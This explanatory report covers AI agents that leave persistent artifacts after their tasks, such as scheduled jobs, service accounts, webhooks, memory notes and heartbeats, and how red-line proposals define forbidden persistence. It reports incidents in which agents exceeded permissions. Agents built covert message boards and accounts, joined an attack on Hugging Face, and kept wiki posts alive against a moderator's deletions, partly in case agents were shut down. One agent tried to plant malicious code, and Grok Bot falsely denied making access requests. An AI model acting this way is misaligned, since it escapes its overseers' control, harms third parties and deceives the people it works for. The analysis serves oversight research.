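# When AI Agents Persist Without Supervision After Their Assigned Task

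## What can an AI agent leave behind when it stops?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. With those tools it can write files, start programs, open accounts and set up schedules, and some of these keep working, or stay ready to work, after the agent has finished. Engineers left such things running long before language models existed, usually on purpose, and much ordinary computing depends on them. Proposals to restrict AI would forbid systems to continue or copy themselves outside human control. To apply such a rule, people must decide which leftovers it covers, and for that they need to know how an agent runs and what it can leave behind.

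### How an agent runs and stops

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, runs its tool calls and controls when it starts and stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer.

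A session is one continuous run of this kind, from the instruction that starts it until the harness stops requesting actions. Bolin calls this a "turn", while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" for the stored log of everything that happened. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that may instruct it.

In Bolin's account, the agent's final message ends the loop and returns control to the user, but the changes that tool calls have made to the machine remain. Those changes are often the main product, and the loop as Bolin describes it has no step that lists or reverses them. The sandbox, the restricted area in which an agent's commands run, doesn't necessarily contain them all either. In Codex, it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

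An artifact is anything an agent created or changed that remains after its session ends. Most artifacts, such as a corrected spreadsheet, are inactive. Persistence is the continued existence of artifacts that can act, or cause action, after the session. These artifacts often rely on a trigger (a stored arrangement that starts activity at a set time or when an event occurs) and a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system).

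### Five artifacts

The five artifacts below don't need the agent's loop to be running. Each depends on other software, so ending the session may not end it.

The oldest thing an agent can leave behind is a scheduled job. On Linux, this is typically a line in a text file called a crontab. The manual page for the format, *crontab(5)*, paraphrases such a line as "run this command at this time on this date". A program called cron loads the stored crontabs and checks whether each job is due in the current minute (Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, 2013, *cron(8)*). The command runs under the user who owns the crontab, and cron mails any output to that owner unless the crontab names another recipient. So a person may get a nightly email about a job they have never heard of, or the mail may go to an account that nobody reads. To remove the job, someone has to delete the line or the whole crontab.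 Vixie and Dean (2019) warn in *crontab(1)* that taking away the user's permission to schedule jobs leaves the existing jobs running until the crontab is gone.

Agents also have their own schedulers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds. The first belongs to a session and runs tasks only while the program is open. Its recurring tasks expire after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run, but resuming the session restores any that haven't expired. The second needs the user's computer to be on but doesn't need an open session. The third runs on Anthropic's servers and continues when the computer is off. If a user asks an agent to check something every morning, the choice of scheduler therefore determines whether the checks stop when the terminal closes or continue even after the computer is turned off.

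A background process is a program already running in a machine's memory, so it needs no trigger. It stops when its work is done, when someone kills it or when the machine shuts down, and it doesn't return after a reboot unless another artifact starts it again. Whether it also stops when the session ends depends on how it was started. Claude Code cleans up its background commands when it exits, according to Aident's *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?*, a vendor's guide that relays the official documentation. Anthropic adds that resuming the session does not restart them. A process started outside the harness's management is not cleaned up this way. A developer's post on DEV Community, for example, runs the agent itself with nohup, the standard Unix command for keeping a program running after its terminal closes.

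An agent can also leave behind a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and the key that software uses to log in to it. The account is stored in the user directory of the system it opens, while the key is stored wherever the agent put it, such as in a configuration file or a password vault. The account is not activated by a clock or an event. It does nothing until someone presents the key, and any copy of the key works. Full removal requires withdrawing the key, which shuts out everyone who holds it, and deleting the account, which removes the identity. An expiry date on the key shuts out its holders but leaves the account in place.

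It matters where an agent's credentials are stored. Anthropic moved access tokens out of reach of the sandbox in its hosted agent service because an attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions. Credentials can also cause trouble without an attacker. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep state between tasks, points out that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

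A webhook is a standing request for another service to send a message to a given web address whenever a certain event happens. The registration is stored on that service's servers, while the receiving address is hosted elsewhere, often by a different owner. When a message arrives, the receiver may add a line to a log or start an agent. Claude Code has a similar arrangement, in which an automated testing system sends news of a failure directly into a session. To remove a webhook properly, someone has to log in to the other service with an account that can delete the registration. Shutting down the receiver stops the effects, but the other service may keep sending messages.

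An agent can also leave memory notes, which are text saved for later sessions in a database or ordinary files. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its notes in a folder of text files. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent works from a context that includes some of these files and may edit them as it works, so one run can change what the next run reads. A note has an effect only if a later session reads it. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* gives the example of the file that describes the agent's identity, which the agent reads at the start of every session.

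When the note is in a single file, deleting the text mostly removes it. Ding and colleagues warn that in more elaborate memory systems, deletion may edit the main store but leave the content in summaries and search indexes made from it. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any way to roll back stored state.

### Heartbeats

Some assistants can act without waiting for a message because the harness wakes the model at regular intervals, a mechanism that OpenClaw and others call a heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* lists a default interval of thirty minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins, so the model wakes 48 or 24 times a day if the owner sets no active hours. Each time, the harness sends a fixed prompt telling the model to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if there is one, follow it strictly, not revive old tasks from earlier chats, and return a set acknowledgement if nothing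 needs attention. The harness then drops the acknowledgement, so the owner sees nothing. Even alerts aren't sent to an outside chat channel until the owner picks one. Zhang and colleagues note that the model processes such a run just like one that a person started.

HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary file that the agent can edit when the owner asks. The owner can also add a line to the prompt inviting the agent to improve the checklist whenever it goes stale, which lets the agent write part of its own future instructions. Setting the interval to zero stops the heartbeat, but deleting the file does not. The harness skips the run if the file is empty, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model works out what to do. OpenClaw also keeps a ledger of work that runs outside the main conversation. Heartbeat runs do not appear in it, according to OpenClaw's *Background tasks*, though the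 underlying transcript can still contain them.

Other products handle this differently. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a heartbeat for the Hermes assistant that fires inside an existing conversation, and only when that conversation is idle, while each run of a scheduled job gets a fresh, isolated session. In Claude Code, when the agent sets its own pace in a repeating loop and a run ends without scheduling another or cancelling the loop, the harness starts one more run about twenty minutes later. If that run doesn't schedule another, the harness ends the loop.

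Such systems are attractive because they can act while their owners are not typing. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a consultant's agent arranged by email for a cleaner to collect his clothes, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when it was done. But "the agent has stopped" means less for these systems than for Codex, because each heartbeat starts a new session without a new request from anyone.

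Ding and colleagues count an agent that runs once a day as always-on if it acts on state it kept from earlier runs, and they exclude one that runs around the clock but resets between requests. Persistence as defined above is broader in one respect, because it also includes a job that runs a plain script every night and never involves the agent again.

### Self-replication and perseverance

Self-replication means an AI system copies itself, which requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and enough software and hardware to run them elsewhere. None of the five artifacts requires self-replication. A crontab entry is a line of text, and its command may involve no AI at all. A webhook or a heartbeat does call the model again, but it can do so by sending a new request to the company that hosts the model. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation with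 every request, so the provider need not store it between calls. When Anthropic's hosted service recovers from a crash, a new harness similarly fetches the log and resumes from the last event. A trigger, a harness and a valid login are enough to restart the work.

Perseverance, the other related concept, is effort within a session, such as trying a fifth repair after four have failed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Perseverance varies independently of persistence, so a model that gives up early can still leave behind a job that runs for years, and one that keeps trying all night may leave only a corrected file.

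### An example: the sales export

Suppose a firm exports its sales figures every night through an outside supplier's service, and one night the export fails. An employee asks an AI agent to repair it. The agent fixes the fault and reports in its final message that the export works again and that a nightly job now runs it. When the session ends, five artifacts remain, and the agent has mentioned only one of them.

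| | Artifact | What sets it going | What ends it | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A nightly job that runs the export | The clock | No end date | The agent named it in its final message |
| (b) | A process that retries failed transfers | Already running | The next reboot | Unreported |
| (c) | A service account with a key | Anyone who presents the key | The key lapses after 90 days | Unreported |
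| (d) | A webhook at the supplier, which starts a new agent session | Each failure of the export | No end date; removal only through an account that the agent opened at the supplier | Unreported |
| (e) | A memory note with the instruction to use the service account | Any later session that reads it | No end date | Visible in the agent's settings |

Real agents have left similar things behind, though rarely in such a neat assortment. An engineer who fixed the export by hand would probably have left (a), and might have forgotten (b).

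The artifacts also work together. If the export fails again in the third week, the supplier's server sends its message, the harness starts a new session, and the agent reads the note, logs in through the service account and starts work. Nobody at the firm has asked for anything that night. After 90 days the key expires, but the webhook still starts sessions and the note still refers the agent to the expired key.

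Persistence is unsupervised when no responsible person knows about it, or when none can effectively control it. Which of these five artifacts meet that definition, and is it because the repair was finished, because nobody responsible knew about the artifact, because nobody at the firm could withdraw it, or because it had no end date?

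## What have agents left behind in tests and real use?

The sales export example is invented. Evidence about real leftovers comes from a few benchmarks and experiments that examine what agents leave behind, several incidents during AI testing in 2026, and a security company's log of one office assistant. Many of these leftovers were inactive, so the evidence is more about leftovers in general than about persistence.

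### Benchmarks that inspect the state afterwards

Agent benchmarks commonly score the state of the system when the agent stops. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether a repair would last and whether the agent had tidied up. The researchers gave 18 combinations of agent program and model the same 12 server jobs, such as restoring power to a machine or recovering a damaged database, with three attempts at each. Every attempt began on a freshly built system. The agent had full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes, and the researchers left the grading checks out of its instructions.

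| Kind of check | What it tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The service works again | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | No open incident record, deployment residue or stale setting remains | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

The cleanup figure comes from only two of the 12 tasks. One reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a central registry. Agents often got the service working again, but they passed just 1 of 54 cleanup checks because they almost always left the open-incident marker in place. In the other task, a job scheduler's settings had drifted, and agents passed 188 of 432 checks (44%). The scheduler task has eight times as many cleanup checks, so it dominates the pooled figure. Weighting the two tasks equally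 would give about 23%. Neither figure estimates how often agents fail to clean up in general, and Gao and colleagues present the pooled figure only as a weakness within this set of tasks.

These leftovers also differ from most of those in the sales export because none of them runs. An incident marker can mislead the next engineer, and a wrong scheduler limit can delay other people's jobs, but neither starts anything. The agent probably didn't create the marker, since the incident began before the agent arrived.

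Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success without checking what else they had to do. Missing cleanup affected all 18 combinations, including the one with the highest overall score, Claude Code running Anthropic's Fable 5. An agent that stops without checking might well leave a retry process running too, but the cleanup checks didn't cover retry processes.

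Operators want the repair itself to survive a restart, but about a fifth of the durability checks failed. A rule telling agents to leave nothing behind could increase that failure rate.

### What the next agent does with leftovers

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that inherit another agent's unfinished work. They first ran three models on tasks from two existing benchmarks: DeepSWE, where the agent changes a code repository, and Terminal-Bench, where it can change a whole machine. They kept a run only if the agent had declared the task complete, made a substantive change and still failed the hidden tests. Two reviewers then checked each candidate. This produced 198 starting states, 165 from DeepSWE and 33 from Terminal-Bench.

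For DeepSWE, the researchers saved the first agent's changes and applied them to a fresh copy of the repository. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the agent's commands on a fresh machine and took a snapshot that preserved running processes as well as files. So the second agent sometimes started on a machine where a virtual computer launched by the first was still running.

Five other models then received the original request and one of these states, with no mention of an earlier attempt. Their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower on DeepSWE, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on Terminal-Bench, than when they started the same tasks clean. DeepSWE success rates fell even though the median state already passed 98.4% of the tests.

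Li and colleagues call the pattern behind many of these failures acceptance bias, in which the second agent lets the inherited work define what remains to be done instead of checking that work against the request. On DeepSWE, every second agent looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them all and started again. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. From a clean start, the same models passed most of those tests. In one run, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the earlier work, ran the tests that came with it, changed no files and reported that it had implemented the requested feature.

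OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, while three other models each did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6-Sol's success rate on DeepSWE still fell by 32 points, because noticing the defect did not always lead to a working repair.

A leftover can therefore shape later work without a trigger or a credential, just by being there when the next agent arrives. The study doesn't establish that an agent would also let an unexplained process it inherited keep running. Its analysis of acceptance bias covers only DeepSWE, where the inherited work was code, and the Terminal-Bench scores don't separate the effect of live processes from that of files and installed software. The study also doesn't show how often agents leave failed work behind, because the researchers selected the 198 states for having failed.

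Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, tested how one run can affect another by replaying fixed tool calls, with no model involved, against a small service that could apply a change after a delay. When two runs shared the service's data, the first run's late change altered the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay above zero. The interference disappeared when each run had its own data, or when the experimenters waited for the change to finish and then restored the data before the second run. Because they chose the delays, the 150 isn't an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere.

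### OpenAI's message boards

In 2026, agents under test affected later runs in much the same way, but through systems that other people were using. On 12 May, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a request for it in an internal software store that many agents shared. OpenAI quotes the note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding notes like this the next day and added their own, until the collection worked as a message board. The notes worked like the memory notes described earlier, except that one agent could write a note and another could read it.

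From 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation set up a lasting user account in the same store, along with plug-ins that could run commands. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June, linked the activity to the evaluation and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. They found the account, the plug-ins and several unauthorised storage areas on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the store offline. For about a week, people at OpenAI knew that agents were misusing the store but not what the agents had installed there.

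OpenAI took the store offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. According to OpenAI, these agents used a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. If that training taught the model to look for such a channel, part of what the earlier agents left behind was in the model's weights, and deleting files or accounts would not have removed it.

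The July activity ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models compromised parts of both companies' systems. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

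Those totals overstate how much was left for later sessions. Many of the agents ran at the same time, so much of the traffic was conversation between them. But agents in further batches, started on 10 and 11 July, found the board already full of advice. OpenAI adds that one agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials there, which made them available to agents in later evaluations. Ending that agent's session would not have removed the credentials from the board.

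Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their datasets missed a small part of the activity, and their review did not cover anything after 13 July. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

### Messages on public wikis

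Another group of OpenAI agents left messages on other people's websites. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents were working on a web research benchmark and exchanged messages for weeks to help one another with it. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed the episode from a wiki's edit history and published their account in September. Most of the posts they found were on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years and that the agents added roughly 17,000 posts. The technology site tbreak puts the researchers' overall total at about 18,000 and cites a separate Reuters count of more than 15,000 edits.

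When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents made backup copies. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes one backup page whose name put it near the end of the deletion sweep, so that it would survive longer. Other posts discussed preserving information in case individual agents were shut down. The agents were working to keep the messages available while the moderator removed them, which is different from forgetting to clean up.

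The moderator could see and delete the pages but had no control over the agents. OpenAI controlled the agents but did not tell the public what had happened until after the researchers published. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company had stayed quiet for weeks. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 websites not in the original report, with signs of activity before and after the period it covered.

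### Accounts and instructions that later agents used

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a direct case of agents using something another agent had left behind. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

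One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, which later agents found and used. In the sales export example, this would be like leaving behind both the service account and the memory note.

Stopping the agents was much quicker than cleaning up after them. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. Ending the runs did not affect the accounts, which were on another company's servers, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left. The two organisations also notified GitHub users whom the model had contacted.

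The testing conditions make it hard to generalise from this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that some agents exceeded their instructions even when the intended solution was available. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent cases. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent's belief would matter if the definition of persistence required intent.

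AISI places its case alongside recent ones reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. In the most serious episode in AISI's report, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have run on the machines of people who installed the project and had no connection to the agent or its operator. It could also have been harder to remove than an account, because deleting it from the project would have protected new users but left existing copies in place.

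### Grok Bot's background check-ins

Grok Bot is an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* relays a report by the security company NewCore, which recorded two Grok Bot agents making 31 unapproved attempts over five days to reach its employees' connected services, including Gmail, Slack, GitHub, Notion and Google Calendar. Some requests arrived while the owners' laptops were switched off.

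One employee had turned the bot down four times in one afternoon when it offered to perform recurring tasks. The bot agreed to stop offering, but the next morning it was again trying to reach connected services. When an employee asked about this, the bot denied making any requests and claimed to have been idle overnight.

All 31 attempts failed. NewCore sends its employees' agent requests through its own MCP Gateway, which asks the user to approve each request and rejects it if nobody responds within three minutes. The findings call for some caution because NewCore measured the problem with its own security tool and, as a security vendor, benefits when customers worry about unsupervised agents. According to NewCore, however, xAI confirmed that the requests came from a built-in feature that lets the bot check connected sources without a new message from the user. If that account is accurate,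 xAI has corroborated the main finding.

The feature resembles the heartbeats described earlier. The trigger was part of the product, so the two bots didn't have to create a schedule or leave one behind. This may also explain why the refusals achieved so little. The employee was arguing with the model, but the software around it apparently controlled the check-ins. xAI has since added a setting that lets an organisation's administrators turn the check-ins off, but they remain on by default.

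NewCore calls such an agent "an unsupervised process running under your identity". That description only partly fits NewCore's own office, where the gateway logged and blocked every attempt. It would fit better at a company that connected the same services without a checkpoint or a log. The 31 attempts can't show how many companies are in that position, or how many background requests Grok Bot makes elsewhere.

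### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

These cases don't show how often agents leave something behind in ordinary deployments. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the testers had made conditions unusually permissive, and many of those actions had nothing to do with leaving something for later. Casheekar and Tangirala also point out that the AISI and OpenAI incidents show that effects outlasted a run in those settings, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

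Published incidents probably also overrepresent leftovers that are easy to notice. OpenAI found the unauthorised account after an outage, AISI's investigation started with unusual network traffic, and the DSEwiki agents added thousands of posts to a site that hardly anyone had edited in years. A forgotten export job that runs for a few seconds each night would be much harder to notice, and we can't tell from published incidents how many leftovers go unnoticed. Surveys of dormant agents in companies get closer to ordinary use, but they miss agents that respondents don't know about.

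A useful estimate would start with a sample of ordinary sessions, including those where nothing went wrong. Researchers would list every process, schedule, account, credential and webhook that each session created, then return weeks later to see which could still have an effect and whether anyone responsible knew about them. Benchmark designers often leave out part of this. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent evaluations and found that it covered resetting or deliberately keeping the environment more often than it covered operations still unfinished when a run ended. They propose that evaluators record, for each run, any operation or resource that could still have an effect after the agent stops.

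## How do existing proposals define forbidden persistence?

Most proposals to restrict AI forbid systems from copying themselves, resisting shutdown or becoming much more capable. These bans don't cover most of the five artifacts from the sales export. The nightly job (a) is a simple test case because it contains no model. The webhook (d) is harder to classify because it starts the model again. The closest existing definition comes from a study of privacy settings, but it describes what users may ask of an agent rather than what agents must never do.

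### Bans on copying

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from several countries. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. The first prohibits any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This prohibition covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

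The nightly job is neither, so an agent could leave a thousand such jobs behind without approval and still comply with the ban on copying. The webhook is less clear, because when the export fails, the harness starts a new session with the same model, which someone might call a copy. By that definition, opening a second chat window would also make a copy, and the ban would cover ordinary use of every hosted model. If "copy" means a copy of the model's weights, the ban allows ordinary use but also allows the webhook.

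The meaning of "improve" is similarly unclear for the memory note (e). An agent that writes down which account to use will probably do the next repair faster, which is a kind of improvement, but IDAIS gives no threshold for how much improvement counts.

The ban also applies to what a system can do, even if it never does it. That makes some sense for self-replication, where one success could be hard to undo. It would be a strange way to regulate what agents leave behind after a task, because any agent with a shell and permission to schedule jobs can add a crontab entry. Banning that ability would mean taking away the shell or the permission.

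Another IDAIS red line does concern actions, prohibiting any AI system from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". A service account that nobody requested (c) could fall under it, since it gives later sessions access they might not otherwise have. Much depends on the meaning of "unduly", which the statement doesn't define. A retry process (b) that gained no new access would presumably be allowed however long it ran.

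IDAIS itself called for more work on turning the red lines into something that people can test.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), nine members of the Forum's council on the future of AI list a similar ban on AI systems autonomously creating copies of themselves. They do not advocate putting it into regulation. They say copying undermines human control, particularly if the system evades shutdown. That reason also applies to the webhook, since the firm can't remove it without the account that the agent opened at the supplier.

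The council members also suggest that a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. A general ban on persistence would do badly on the last two criteria, because a nightly export harms nobody, and the same job can be a nuisance in one firm and the whole purpose of the task in another. They add that a red line on AI behaviour holds even when a person has asked for the behaviour. People often ask for scheduled jobs, so a workable ban would have to depend on more than whether the job exists.

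### How evaluators define a copy

Evaluators need a definition precise enough to score against. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) define self-replication as an AI system autonomously creating "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device it can access. The copy has to run as a service that accepts instructions, so copying the files alone doesn't count, and it must be able to survive if the original stops. Because the copy has the same functionality, it can also replicate itself.

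In the researchers' tests, the system had to gain access to the target device, transfer its code and weights, and start the model and then the agent software there. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if both were running and answering queries. They gave each of 32 systems ten attempts and concluded that 11 could replicate themselves.

None of the artifacts in the sales export meets this definition:

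| Artifact | Is it running? | Can it do what the agent does? | Can it survive without the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nightly job | Only during the export | No | Yes |
| (b) Retry process | Yes, until the next reboot | No | Yes |
| (c) Service account and key | No | No | Yes |
| (d) Webhook | It starts a session after a failure | Yes, during that session | Only while the provider still serves the model |
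| (e) Memory note | No | No | The text can, but it needs a later session to have any effect |

The webhook comes closest. Pan and colleagues mainly chose models whose weights are public because a system that relies on a company's server can't make an independent copy. They point out that if OpenAI shut down the server, the original and its replica would both stop. The sessions that the webhook starts also depend on the developer's servers. This dependence matters to someone worried about AI surviving a shutdown by its developer, but it helps the firm little because the firm doesn't control those servers.

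Pan and colleagues define self-replication without reference to permission. "No human intervention" means that nobody helped the system while it worked, and in the main tests the researchers had told it to replicate. A copy that someone had approved would therefore still count as self-replication, whereas IDAIS objects only to copying without approval and assistance. Lack of supervision is also different from lack of permission for leftover jobs, because an owner may have wanted a job to run with nobody watching.

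### Shutdown and loss of control

Some proposals concern stopping AI systems, which is closer to the problem of leftovers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers give examples but don't endorse any particular line. One example, similar to the IDAIS ban on copying, covers systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Unlike the IDAIS ban, it doesn't also require human assistance. Another example, the termination principle, would prohibit developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost".

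Whether this covers what an agent leaves behind depends on what counts as part of the system. For example, the GitHub accounts of AISI's agents outlasted their runs. AISI terminated the system promptly if it consists only of the model and its harness, but not if it also includes whatever the agents set up.

A product could satisfy the narrow reading of the principle with a stop button that leaves every schedule and webhook in place. The webhook in the sales export would violate the broad reading, because nobody at the firm can promptly delete it. But the broad reading would also make termination much harder, since someone would have to find everything the agent had ever set up, including on other companies' servers.

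Legislators have mostly written about loss of control over models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI assess the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The nightly export job doesn't affect that ability, and it would still run the next night if the provider withdrew the model.

California's SB 53 comes a little closer because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The firm could argue that the agent did this when it registered the webhook through an account only it could use. But the definition applies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The law separately treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, but only if it causes death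 or bodily injury.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was worded more broadly. Its definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, which describes the webhook's midnight sessions fairly well. But the behaviour also had to show an increased risk of critical harm, again on the scale of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. None of these definitions mentions jobs, accounts or credentials that an agent leaves behind.

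### Limits on training

A much stricter proposal might still not apply to the sales export. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better training methods and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities.

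Existing models could keep running there, and Scher and colleagues say there are legitimate reasons to let them. The nightly job and the retry process don't train anything, and they can run on an ordinary computer. The webhook only calls a model that already exists. The memory note changes what the agent does without changing the model's parameters, and the draft's definition of frontier training methods excludes such techniques, including prompting.

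Even self-replication wouldn't count as training, because copying a model's weights doesn't change them. A small enough copy could also run on a group of chips below the threshold for monitoring.

The draft allows for mechanisms that disable chips remotely if inspectors can't verify how their owners are using them. Disabling the provider's chips would stop the agent sessions that the webhook starts, but not the nightly job.

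Scher and colleagues focus on training partly because, they argue, inspectors can verify whether someone is creating a new AI much more easily than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They acknowledge that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm in use, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. A rule about agents that persist after their task would belong with those measures and would be hard to verify for the same reason.

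### Asking an agent to leave

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, address leftovers more directly. They propose a set of preferences that users should be able to express and have companies respect, covering everything from what data an agent collects to which decisions it makes alone. One category, which they call persistence, concerns whether an agent may stay in the user's environment after finishing its task. It contains three preferences:

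- **No presence after the task.** When the task is complete, the agent's "access, integrations, scheduled jobs, and entry points" go. The user has to invoke or install the agent again before it can do anything else.
- **No unprompted activity.** The agent may stay installed, but it has to wait for the user to call on it. Until then it may not begin work, watch what the user is doing, act on a schedule or send reminders.
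- **No expansion of scope.** The agent may remain and act on its own within its original task, but it may not enter new applications or devices, take on new roles or gain new access without the user's direction.

The preferences are nested, so a user who chooses the first also gets the other two, and a user who chooses the second also gets the third.

The first preference covers much of the sales export, since the nightly job is a scheduled job, the service account provides access, and the webhook is an entry point. The list doesn't name the retry process, but it would be odd to remove the schedule and leave the process running. Kochar and colleagues cover stored data under a separate default, which lets an agent keep data only as long as the task requires, so the memory note would normally be removed too.

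But removing the nightly job might undo the repair the employee asked for. The preference works only if someone can tell which jobs belong to the agent, which belong to the firm, and when the agent's task is over.

The second preference would stop the webhook from starting sessions without a request and would rule out Grok Bot's background check-ins. However, it exempts activity necessary for the agent's persistence. This exception may be meant for routine upkeep, such as keeping a connection open, but a company could use it to justify a lot of background activity. The third preference is the weakest, but it would still rule out the service account and the account at the supplier if the employee hadn't directed the agent to obtain them.

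These are preferences, so users can decline to use them, for example to let an agent watch their inbox all night. Users could not opt out of a red line. Kochar and colleagues say it is worth considering whether agents should, as a general principle, persist as little as possible, but they leave that question outside their study.

Their approach also depends on who counts as the user. The moderator of DSEwiki, for example, wasn't using OpenAI's agents and had no settings to change. The supplier in the sales export is in a similar position.

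### What current products offer

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies to see which controls already existed. They started with the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies, added two companies with popular chatbots, and dropped four that had no suitable product. A language model found candidate pages and helped categorise the controls, and the researchers reviewed the results.

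| Preference | Control the researchers looked for | Products offering it |
|---|---|---|
| No presence after the task | Revoke the agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| No unprompted activity | Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| No expansion of scope | Limit the apps, sites, files and networks it can reach | 21 of 28 (75%) |

The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product. Controls on what an agent can access are common, but fewer than half of the relevant products document a way to remove the agent's access and clear its working state.

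Even the 11 products in the first row may not satisfy the first preference, which Kochar and colleagues define as removal when the task ends. A button for revoking access has no effect until someone presses it, and a user can delete a scheduled task only after learning that it exists. A product's own list of scheduled tasks might not include a line that the agent added to the machine's crontab.

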